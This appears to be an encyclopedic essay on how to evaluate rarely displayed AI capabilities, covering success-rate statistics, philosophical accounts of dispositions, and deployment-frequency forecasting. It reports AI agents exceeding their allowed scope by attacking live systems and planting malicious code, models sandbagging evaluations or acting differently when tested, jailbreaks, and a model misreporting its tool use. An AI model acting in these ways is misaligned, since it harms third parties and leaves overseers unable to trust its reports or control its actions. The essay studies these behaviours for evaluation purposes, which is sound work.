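# How to evaluate rare but strong latent capabilities in AI models

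## What a rarely displayed capability is

In AI evaluation, a latent capability is something a model can do but rarely or never does in ordinary use or standard tests. A language model might write a working exploit for a software flaw in only three of a thousand attempts, or fail every time until someone gives it a particular tool or words the request in a particular way. Such capabilities matter because developers and regulators base release decisions on what a model can do. They test it for dangerous abilities, and if it reaches a set level, called a gating threshold, they require safeguards or hold the model back. A capability that appears in three of a thousand attempts is hard to classify under this scheme because someone has to decide whether those successes count.

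On one view, a model has a capability even if it rarely displays it, because a capability is a disposition, and a glass is fragile whether or not anyone drops it. Others judge by how often the model displays the capability in use. One could also hold that whether the model has the capability depends on who can bring it out and how much effort that takes.

### Why the same prompt succeeds once and fails the next time

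A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. If the temperature setting is zero, the software picks the most probable token; above zero, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so an unlikely token can appear early and change the rest of the answer. *LLMbench* (2026), a workbench for reading model outputs closely, has a mode that sends the same prompt to a model three to twenty times. In a set of five runs of one prompt with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the first three answers were 442, 409 and 368 words long.

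Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of this variation. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) still found differences between runs at that setting, and most commercial providers either do not let users control the random seed or do not keep results repeatable when they change their infrastructure.

Averages hide much of the variation. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports running each model three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the scores moved by less than one point, but the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on one benchmark of 100 questions. For a rare capability, the useful quantity is the success rate rather than the benchmark score. The success rate, written p, is the share of attempts at a task that succeed under stated conditions.

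### Capability, propensity and elicitation

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the conditions of a test include how the tester accesses the model, settings such as temperature, any tools, the token or query budget, and the hardware. Together with the prompt, these make up the background conditions. A claim that a model can do X is incomplete unless it specifies them.

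A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, rather than what it usually does. Much of the later disagreement is about which conditions count as suitable. Few people would object to giving the model a clear prompt and a working code interpreter, but allowing a thousand retries or a week of further training is more contentious.

A propensity is what a model tends to do when several courses are open to it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says that safety assessments measure capabilities and propensities, and predicts that propensities will matter more as models become less limited in what they can do. A propensity can keep a model from showing a capability it has. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It can find the best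 allocation, and does so when age and gender are not involved, but a bias in how it assigns responsibilities leads it to choose worse ones. The failure comes from a propensity, so a test that recorded only the failure would understate what the system can do.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also express the distinction between capability and propensity mathematically. The standard model of test-taking gives the chance of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply failure changes to success, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success, but too much of a propensity can be as harmful as too little. For example, if a model can choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless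 model might choose the 1% chance instead, and a timid one the certain $10. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling as the propensity increases, so that success is likely within a band between them.

The single curve for ability never reaches zero, so it has no point at which ability stops. On this curve, a success rate of 1% means an ability well below the difficulty of the task. This follows from the formula and does not show that every AI model could do everything with enough tries.

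Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, lists several techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it access to a command line or the internet, generate several answers and keep the best, or use a scaffold, which is software that leads the model through rounds of decisions and corrections. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. If that is even roughly right, a test that asks each question once, without tools, will produce results far below what a determined user could get.

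### Four reasons why a capability seldom shows

The simplest reason a model rarely displays a capability is chance. The model has a small probability of getting a hard task right, so most attempts fail. Anyone who keeps trying under the same conditions will probably see a success eventually.

A capability can also be rare because it appears only under unusual conditions. The model may need a tool that the tester did not supply, a longer token budget or an odd phrasing, and without it the success rate can be zero however often the tester tries. Keeping the best of several candidate answers involves both chance and conditions, because it is an elicitation technique that makes a chance success fairly dependable, provided somebody can recognise the good answer.

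Training can also suppress a capability. After the main training run, developers fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples or rewards), often to make it refuse dangerous requests. A model that has learned to refuse may still be able to comply. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways developers could hide a capability by accident. They might try to make a model unlearn something dangerous but use a method too shallow to remove the ability. Or they might train a model to stop refusing but correct only its open refusals, in which case it may learn to do the task badly instead of openly refusing.

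Finally, a model may underperform on purpose. Sandbagging is performing below one's ability in an evaluation, whether strategically, in pursuit of some other goal, or because of training. Taylor and colleagues think that frontier models already have many of the prerequisites for strategic sandbagging, including some awareness of being tested, the ability to behave differently when they are, and the ability to imitate a weaker system. They add that current models would probably not get past basic monitoring. Much of the experimental work therefore uses stand-ins, such as password-locked models, which researchers train to show a capability only when the prompt contains a set string.

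These causes can overlap. For example, refusal training may leave a small success rate that looks exactly like chance. The cause matters to a tester because more attempts under the same conditions work well when the model fails by chance, but may not help at all when it lacks a tool or does badly whenever it recognises a test.

### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguished between what could cause harm and what is likely to cause it long before language models existed. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write safety standards for products and systems, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm.

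A drum of solvent in a locked store is a hazard even when nobody opens the door. The risk depends on who has the key, how often they go in and whether the sprinklers work. Similarly, a model that can write exploits is a hazard even when nobody asks it for one. Exposure grows with the number of people who have access to the model. The hazardous event is someone getting a working exploit that they intend to use, and monitoring or a quick software patch may limit the harm.

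So frequency is part of the definition of risk but not of hazard. This favours calling a rare capability a hazard but doesn't settle the question, because one can still deny that a success rate of one in a million makes a model a potential source of harm. The label also commits nobody to much, since the ISO/IEC guide assumes that all products contain hazards and asks only for a tolerable level of risk. The guide's instruction to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is more relevant to AI. It defines this as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. It is easy to predict that a user who gets a useless answer will try again.

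The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard a little differently, as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. By that definition, a capability that nobody is using would not be a hazard. The ISO/IEC definition suits latent capabilities better because a source of harm can exist without being in use.

Gating thresholds concern hazard rather than risk. A gating threshold is a level of measured capability, whereas a risk threshold, in the same glossary, separates acceptable from unacceptable risks. A developer who uses a gating threshold therefore acts on what a model can do before anyone has worked out how often harm would follow. This means that how the developer counts rare successes directly affects the decision.

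### Two models with the same score

Suppose a laboratory tests two models, A and B, on many prompts that ask for the same dangerous task in different words. Both models succeed in 1% of attempts overall. Model A succeeds every time on 1% of the prompts and never on the rest, while Model B succeeds 1% of the time on every prompt.

A test that tries each prompt once cannot distinguish model A from model B. If the laboratory draws 100 prompts at random and makes one attempt at each, it should expect one success from either model. Repeated attempts at the same prompt can distinguish them. If the laboratory draws one prompt at random and tries it 100 times, A has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, because it succeeds only if the tester drew a good prompt, while B has a 63% chance. A tester who has already seen a success can also send that prompt again. A will succeed again, while B has a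 99% chance of failing.

In the test-taking formula, A has a very sharp curve, and one prompt in a hundred is just easy enough for it. Every prompt is too hard for B by the same margin.

Real models look like a mixture. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how reliably language models can use particle-physics software, ran ten models five times on each of 28 tasks with the same prompts and settings. Average scores hardly changed between runs. Of the 280 pairs of model and task, 231 gave the same result in all five runs, as A would on any prompt, while 49 switched between pass and fail at least once. But five runs are far too few to find rare successes. A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time would fail all five runs in 95% of cases, and would then appear unable to do the task.

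### Repeated attempts, and what a run of failures rules out

The 63% comes from a short calculation. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which the field calls pass@k, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 1% and k = 100 that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Small rates grow quickly under repetition:

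| Success rate p | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Testers who have seen no success in n attempts often face the reverse problem of working out how high p could still be. Surgeons have the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave them a rule from the statistician Hanley: after n cases without a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. The rule comes from setting the probability of no complications in n cases, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for p. The exact solution is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and 3/n is very close to it once n passes 30.

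To rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs at least 299 attempts without a success, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995 attempts, and ruling out 0.01% takes almost 30,000. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 299 attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time, not that the model has a 95% probability of being safe.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The results were compatible with a true rate as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another. The higher figure comes from a smaller series and doesn't mean that those surgeons were worse.

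Both formulas assume independent attempts under fixed conditions. Model A's attempts at a single prompt are not independent, because if the first fails, the rest will too. With its overall rate of 1% and k = 100, the first formula gives 63%, but the true chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at a single random prompt is 1%. Likewise, 299 failures on one prompt limit the success rate only for that prompt. To get a limit for the whole pool, a tester has to draw a fresh prompt at random for each attempt. Even then, a model that always succeeds on one prompt in 200 would fail all 299 attempts about 22% of the time, and anyone who knew a prompt that works would succeed every time.

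Keeping the conditions fixed is harder, because so many things count as conditions. A limit that testers obtained with bare prompts does not apply to the same model once it has a code interpreter or a user has fine-tuned it. If the model behaves differently when tested, the 299 failed attempts give an upper limit only on its success rate during testing.

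## The view that a capability is a disposition

On the dispositional view, a capability is a disposition, meaning a property that consists in how a thing would respond under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Fragility is a disposition. A wine glass that has never broken is still fragile, because it would break if somebody dropped it. Likewise, on this view, a model that would write a working exploit given a suitable prompt and tools already has that capability, even if no user ever asks for one.

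This view has several strengths. A model has no record of use before release, so a developer deciding whether to release it has to ask what it would do. Testers who reword a prompt after a failure also seem to assume that the model already has or lacks the ability before they find the right wording. The view also places the capability in the model itself. Two copies of the same weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds) have the same capabilities, even if one runs behind a company's safety filters and the other on a stranger's computer.

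On this view, a long run of failures is evidence that a model lacks a capability, but failing repeatedly isn't the same as lacking it. It is hard to say what "would" means, and philosophers struggled with this question long before anyone asked it about AI.

### Finks and masks

In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis rejects the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, which holds that a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it met the stimulus. He says that all philosophers used to think something like this, and he credits the refutation to C.B. Martin, who published it in 1994.

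Martin's example is a live wire fitted with a device called an electro-fink. The wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, but the device makes it go dead the moment anything touches it, so it would not conduct. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it. He points out that a fast circuit-breaker would have the same effect, since it only has to cut the current before the process is complete. The electro-fink can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live on contact. That wire would conduct if touched, even though it isn't live until then.

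An AI service could have a finkish capability. Suppose a company runs a strong model alongside a program that looks for signs of exploit-writing and, when it finds them, swaps in a weak model partway through the answer. Until someone asks for an exploit, the service has everything it needs to write one, but anyone who asked would get nothing usable. The counterpart of the dead wire is a model that gains a capability during the test, which may happen when a tester fine-tunes it until it succeeds.

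A mask blocks the display of a disposition without removing it. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) takes from Johnston and Bird, is a fragile glass in protective packing. The packing doesn't change the glass, but it would keep the glass from breaking if someone struck it. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), compare this to a language model with a perfect content filter that stops every harmful output before the user sees it. They say that the model keeps its general ability, which the filter masks, while the system of model and filter lacks the ability.

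Lewis repaired the conditional analysis by adding a condition about the object's intrinsic properties. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that together with a blow would cause it to break if the glass kept that property long enough. This deals with finks, because the service would have written the exploit if the strong model had stayed in place until the answer was complete. It doesn't deal with masks, because a glass in packing keeps its structure and still survives the blow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's answer was to make the stimulus more specific, so that the disposition is to break when struck without packing. Choi and Gundersen use this move for finks as well, and conclude that the simple analysis was right all along.

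For most practical purposes, it makes little difference who is right. Everyone agrees that the exploit gets through only when the filter is off, and a claim can avoid the dispute by specifying whether the filter is on. Refusal training is a harder case because it changes the model's weights, so there is no separate filter to remove. Choi imagines an object just like a fragile glass, except that something inside it would remove the fragile structure if anyone struck it. He denies that this object is fragile, while Clarke, Fara and others reject his general claim that finks and masks cannot be internal. If Choi is right, a model whose weights made it refuse every time would not be disposed to write exploits on request, even if those weights contained the knowledge to do so. Real refusal training is seldom that thorough, and Harding and Sharadin point out that jailbreaks (prompts that get around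 refusals) still make models do things they normally refuse to do.

### The conditional analysis of model abilities

Harding and Sharadin draw on this literature to develop an account of capability for AI models. They begin with three requirements, which they illustrate with the example of whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

One requirement is reliability, because Kevin may get a single vase right by luck. The extreme case is UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with all tokens equally likely. UNIFORM could produce anything a language model could, including a working exploit, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 50-token passage would be 1 in 10^250. If a non-zero chance were enough for a capability, UNIFORM would be able to do everything that can be done in text. Harding and Sharadin say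 it has very few abilities.

An account of capability should also separate competence from performance. Kevin doesn't lose his ability to spot forgeries when the light is bad. Similarly, a model often does better when the prompt asks it to reason step by step, and it is natural to say that the prompt brought out an ability the model already had.

The remaining requirement, non-coincidence, rules out success for the wrong reason. Kevin might have memorised these particular vases, or he might be sorting them by wear when the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which those rules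 failed. Metaphysicians call a similar case a mimic. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because striking it makes a distinctive sound, and a man who hates that sound would come and tear the dish apart.

Harding and Sharadin think that most people who work on machine learning hold the simpler view that a model can do something if it does so reliably under some set of background conditions. That view meets the reliability requirement and allows for competence, but it also counts coincidental successes as capabilities. They therefore add a condition about what the model is "trying" to do. On their definition, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. They put "trying" in inverted commas because the account doesn't depend on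 the model having intentions.

The test of whether a model is trying to do a task is whether its output changes when it should and stays the same when it should. Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If the user changes 23 to 24, a model that is adding should give a different answer. If the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead, it should still answer 57. Now suppose the prompt began with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The model would still answer 57 for 23 + 34, but it would also answer 57 for 24 + 34, so it isn't adding. If the instruction was to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model might happen to output 57, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" would probably change the number. In both cases the instruction explains the output better than addition does.

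Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a protocol with five steps:

1. Decide what will count as doing X, and generate many queries, which are particular instances of the task.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps under each.
3. Turn each query into an input, run it through the model and record the output.
4. Check each output with a test registered in advance, and throw away those that were not attempts at X.
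5. If the model reliably succeeded on the queries it attempted under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it can do X. If there is no such set, conclude that it cannot.

A negative result at step 5 is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Success under one set of conditions proves the capability, but the definition covers every possible set and a tester tries only a few, so failure under all of those does not disprove it.

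The test for trying is also less general than the addition example suggests. Harding and Sharadin admit that in tasks such as translation almost any change to the input is relevant, and that behaviour alone may not settle the best explanation of an output, in which case testers may have to look inside the model. Random sampling causes a further problem. An exploit has many correct forms, and a model running above temperature zero will write a different one each time even if the prompt stays the same. Taken literally, the test would imply that the model was not trying. A tester would have to compare what the outputs do rather than their wording.

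Sandbagging is harder to detect. A model could add correctly and then give an answer one too high. Its answer would change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it would pass the test for trying. But because its answers would always be wrong, a tester following the protocol would conclude that it cannot add. The definition itself may avoid this mistake, since "add and then go one higher" explains the outputs better than "add" does, but a tester would have to think of that explanation first.

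### What the analysis says about models A and B

Model A from the previous section always succeeds on one wording in a hundred and never on the others, while model B succeeds 1% of the time on every wording.

The wording of a prompt is one of the background conditions, so under this analysis a tester may hold it constant. With one of the good wordings, A succeeds every time and therefore has the capability, even though 99% of wordings fail. The good wording must not give away the answer. The tester can check this by changing the software flaw and seeing whether the exploit changes to match. If the claim is that A can write exploits in general, the wording must also work for other flaws, because success on one flaw shows only that A can exploit that flaw.

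Whether B has the capability depends on how it fails, because the protocol counts only attempts. No wording raises B's success rate above 1%, but the example doesn't say what B does in the other 99% of cases. Suppose a tester runs B 1,000 times and gets 10 working exploits. If the other 990 outputs are broken exploits, B succeeds in only 1% of its attempts, which is too low for any demanding standard of reliability, so it lacks the capability. If 985 of them are refusals and only 5 are broken exploits, the tester excludes the refusals and finds that B succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts. In that case, B looks like a fairly competent model that hardly ever agrees to help.

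This is the analysis's most useful contribution for rare capabilities, because it gives a tester a reason to read the failures as well as count the successes. Harding and Sharadin say evaluators should be wary of claiming that a model has the ability when it tries on only a very narrow range of queries. Fifteen attempts are not many, and they may all come from easy versions of the task.

B might also pass if the conditions allowed more than one draw. The sampling procedure is a background condition too, so a tester could in principle specify a program that draws 1,000 answers and keeps one that works. Whether to credit this success to B or to the program is debatable, and depends on how the program identifies a working answer.

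Harding and Sharadin give no number for how reliable a model must be to count as having a capability. They say in a footnote that the bar should vary with the capability, and that for something as harmful as hate speech, even one set of circumstances that brings it out could be cause for worry. This is a large concession for anyone writing a gating threshold, because it might reduce the reliability requirement to almost nothing for the capabilities that matter most to safety.

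A sensible reading is that success under one set of conditions, however unusual, may be enough for concern, provided that it isn't an accident. Without that proviso, UNIFORM would be a dangerous model. A clearly meets this standard. B meets it if most of its failures are refusals, but if they are failed exploits, a single success doesn't settle whether it does.

### Whether a fine-tuned model is the same model

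If a model has a capability whenever it would show it under some set of conditions, then which capabilities it has depends largely on what counts as a condition. A system prompt surely counts, but it is much less clear that a week of further training does, because training changes the model being tested.

Harding and Sharadin propose a rule for separating a model from its background conditions, which they call the fixed point perspective. If evaluators hold a feature fixed across all their evaluations of a model, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model. Whatever they vary is a background condition. Based on current practice, Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights, which together turn a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They count everything else as background, including the software that splits text into tokens, the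 sampling method, hidden instructions from the developer and content filters.

So a fine-tuned model is a new model, because its weights are different. They argue that fine-tuning an old model is not different in kind from training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. Counting unlimited training as a condition would also imply, absurdly, that a network with random weights can already write exploits, since enough training would teach it how.

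They still allow that fine-tuning can be evidence about the original model. If a model learns to do something after very little training, compared with what it took to build the model, it probably had the ability before. They suggest that the computing power needed might measure how hard the capability is to elicit. This is a sensible compromise, but it turns a yes-or-no question into a matter of degree, and someone still has to decide how much training is too much to be evidence that the model already had the ability.

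The rule also depends on evaluators' current practice. Fine-tuning is now a standard elicitation method. If every serious evaluation included it, the weights would no longer be held fixed, and fine-tuning would become a background condition under the rule. Harding and Sharadin would probably not object, since they describe the choice as largely conventional. But a regulator would have to write the convention down. Otherwise, a developer could pass a test by pointing out that the dangerous, fine-tuned version was technically another model.

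Harding and Sharadin argue that refusal training usually leaves a model's abilities intact and changes how often the model tries to use them. Among their reasons are that it changes the weights little compared with earlier training, that further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and that jailbreaks get around it. If refusal training worked so well that no prompt could make a model try to produce hate speech, they think most people would say the model had lost the ability. Under their definition, the model might still have it, because it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

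Harding and Sharadin take their repair from Mandelkern and colleagues' work on human abilities. On that account, an agent is able to do X only if something is practically available to it such that, if it tried to do that, it would typically do X. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring practical availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as the action. An action is then available to the extent that the model is likely to do it. This makes the definition depend on frequency again, a consequence they don't dwell on. If a model tried only once in a million runs, the action would be available to it only to a very small degree, and the account would need a further rule for deciding whether that was enough.

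### Dispositions as proportions

Manley and Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), explicitly include frequency in their account of dispositions. They argue that finks and masks are only two of seven problems for conditional analyses, and that their own approach solves all seven.

Another problem is similar to the case of model A. *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (Vetter, 2011) describes their example of a very sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. If the block lands on a particular corner, at just the right angle and with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. Nobody would call the block fragile on that account. A crystal glass is still fragile even if one odd way of dropping it does no damage. So an object doesn't have to break under all conditions to be fragile, but breaking under one precise set of conditions isn't enough.

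Manley and Wasserman conclude that an object is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if it would do so in "some suitable proportion" of the specific cases in which the stimulus occurs. Fragility then comes in degrees, as it should, because one glass can break in more of these cases than another. Finks and masks are also no longer counterexamples. A glass in packing still counts as fragile because it would break in many of the cases where the packing is absent.

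This view conflicts with Harding and Sharadin's analysis over model A. On their analysis, one good wording is enough for A to have the capability. But if prompts are the cases, A is like the concrete block, since it would succeed in only 1% of them. Whether it has the capability then depends on whether 1% is a suitable proportion.

B raises a problem that Vetter found in the proposal. She imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however anyone drops it. The object is obviously fragile, yet it is not strictly true of any way of dropping it that it would break, because each time it might survive. B is an extreme version of this object, with only a 1% chance of succeeding each time. If a case is a prompt, then there is no prompt on which B would succeed, so the proportion of cases in which it would succeed is zero.

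Vetter solves this by making the cases as specific as possible, so that each covers the whole course of events, including how any chance process turns out. For a language model, every random draw becomes a separate case. A and B then both succeed in 1% of cases. The refinement deals with chance, but it also removes the difference between a model that someone can make succeed every time and one that nobody can.

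The weak point of the account is the word "suitable". Vetter works through some examples. A typical fragile thing might break in 70% of the cases in which somebody drops it. Manley and Wasserman would call a man disposed to become violent in the evening if he did so on about a third of evenings. And if fragility means a disposition to break in any situation, including sitting safely in a cupboard, a fragile glass may break in fewer than 1% of cases. Vetter objects that a proportion that can be almost anything between none and all explains very little. She prefers to drop the stimulus and let the required proportion be low for every disposition, not far above a bare possibility. On that version a success rate of 1% might well be enough, but the account would still need a way to exclude UNIFORM.

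The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to counting possible cases because there are infinitely many and nobody has said how to weight them. The first problem is less serious for a language model, which has a finite number of possible prompts because its vocabulary is fixed and its input length is limited. Weighting is still a problem. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so if every string counted equally, even a model that is excellent at writing exploits would succeed on a negligible proportion of them. A useful proportion has to give more weight to prompts that somebody might actually send.

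## The view that frequency in use is what matters

Someone can accept that a model has abilities it never displays and still hold that a safety decision should depend on how often the model does something dangerous when people use it.

The main argument for this view is that expected harm depends on how often harmful events occur. If people use a model N times a year, a share q of those uses leads to a harmful event, and each event does harm s on average, the expected harm for the year is N × q × s, which can't be calculated without q. Rare events can still matter on this view, because a large N or s can make up for a small q. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations will occur about a thousand times in a billion. The view also implies that two models with the same abilities can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

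Supporters can add that the mere possibility of a harmful output doesn't separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Unless the software cuts off the least likely tokens, random sampling gives almost any text some chance of appearing. If that chance were enough to make a model hazardous, a homework helper would be as hazardous as an expert hacking model, and so would UNIFORM, which picks tokens at random. Harding and Sharadin's reliability requirement excludes UNIFORM, but someone still has to decide what rate counts as reliable.

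People with access to a model's logs can also check a claim about a rate. If a developer forecasts that a model will deceive users in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, they can later count how often it did. The claim that a model has a hidden ability is much harder to refute, because there are always more conditions to try. In practice, few people have access to the logs. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see this evidence, because users' conversations are private.

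### When nobody selects the output

The case for frequency is strongest when an agent acts without being asked, for example by breaking into a system that nobody told it to touch. No one is choosing among its attempts, so every run has effects, and the operator mainly needs to know what share of runs will go wrong. By contrast, a low success rate may not protect anyone from a user who wants an exploit, because that user can throw away 999 bad answers and keep the good one.

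The AI Security Institute (AISI) came across such behaviour by accident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks for agents to attack. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

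The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block this kind of activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going beyond its scope. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, the prompt listed the networks in scope but did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

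Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in 44 runs combined. The runs were not independent, since one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. Still, an operator about to repeat the test with Mythos 5 would learn more from the 21% rate than from being told that the model is capable of such actions.

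AISI later tested for this behaviour deliberately, as described in its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Language models simulated the entire cyber evaluation, so no action reached a real system. AISI again switched off the classifiers, and the prompt asked the model only to complete the evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response.

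A completed attack requires both a tendency to attack and the skill to finish, so the 29.2% figure reflects both. A model that scores zero might be unwilling, unable or both. The figure also depends on how the simulating models portrayed the outside world.

### Forecasting a rate before release

AISI's tests were far from ordinary use. A developer who wants to know how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use needs an estimate before release, when there is no usage data for that model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, propose a way to make one. They take users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader (another model with fixed instructions) counts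 how often each known kind occurs.

They write r_c(X → Y) for the rate of misbehaviour c when model X continues conversations from the deployment of model Y. They use it to estimate r_c(X), the rate once people are using X. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the result with the estimate.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. For categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the categories that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older method that uses prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before.

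The estimates of the rates themselves were rougher, generally within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

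They also compared the simulation with a simple guess that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than the guess. But among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer in 8. This is a modest result, but those are the categories where a developer most needs a warning.

The simulation has a clearer advantage in being harder for models to recognise as a test. A detector model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated deployments. Outsiders can also use the method, although less accurately. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent private data.

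Very rare events are still a problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, yet a service handling a billion would produce about a hundred cases. To estimate events too rare to sample directly, they suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, and they also recommend other methods aimed at such risks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) likewise presents simulation as a complement to targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Neither document claims that frequency in use is the only thing that matters.

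### Separating ability from tendency

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise the usual practice of reporting a propensity as a single rate. The rate depends on the mix of situations in the test, and if those situations vary in difficulty, the rate also fails to separate what the model tends to do from what it can do. Both criticisms apply to the 29.2% rate for Astra.

Using averages to measure capability raises a similar problem. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that treating an average score as a capability assumes that each result is a true score plus random error. With AI models, some of the error isn't random, because wording, sampling settings and context shift performance systematically. Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of wording cancel out over all the ways people would naturally phrase a question. But a benchmark usually contains only one phrasing of each question,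 so these effects may not cancel out in its average.

A more refined approach treats success rates as evidence of a capability without equating the two. Testers grade tasks by what they demand, measure how success falls as the demands rise, and infer the level of ability that best explains the pattern. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent looking for a reward behind a wall. The agent has to understand that the hidden reward still exists, remember which wall it is behind, and find a way there. A failure alone doesn't show which of these abilities the agent lacks, but if it does well on other tasks that demand memory and navigation, it probably doesn't understand that hidden objects still exist.

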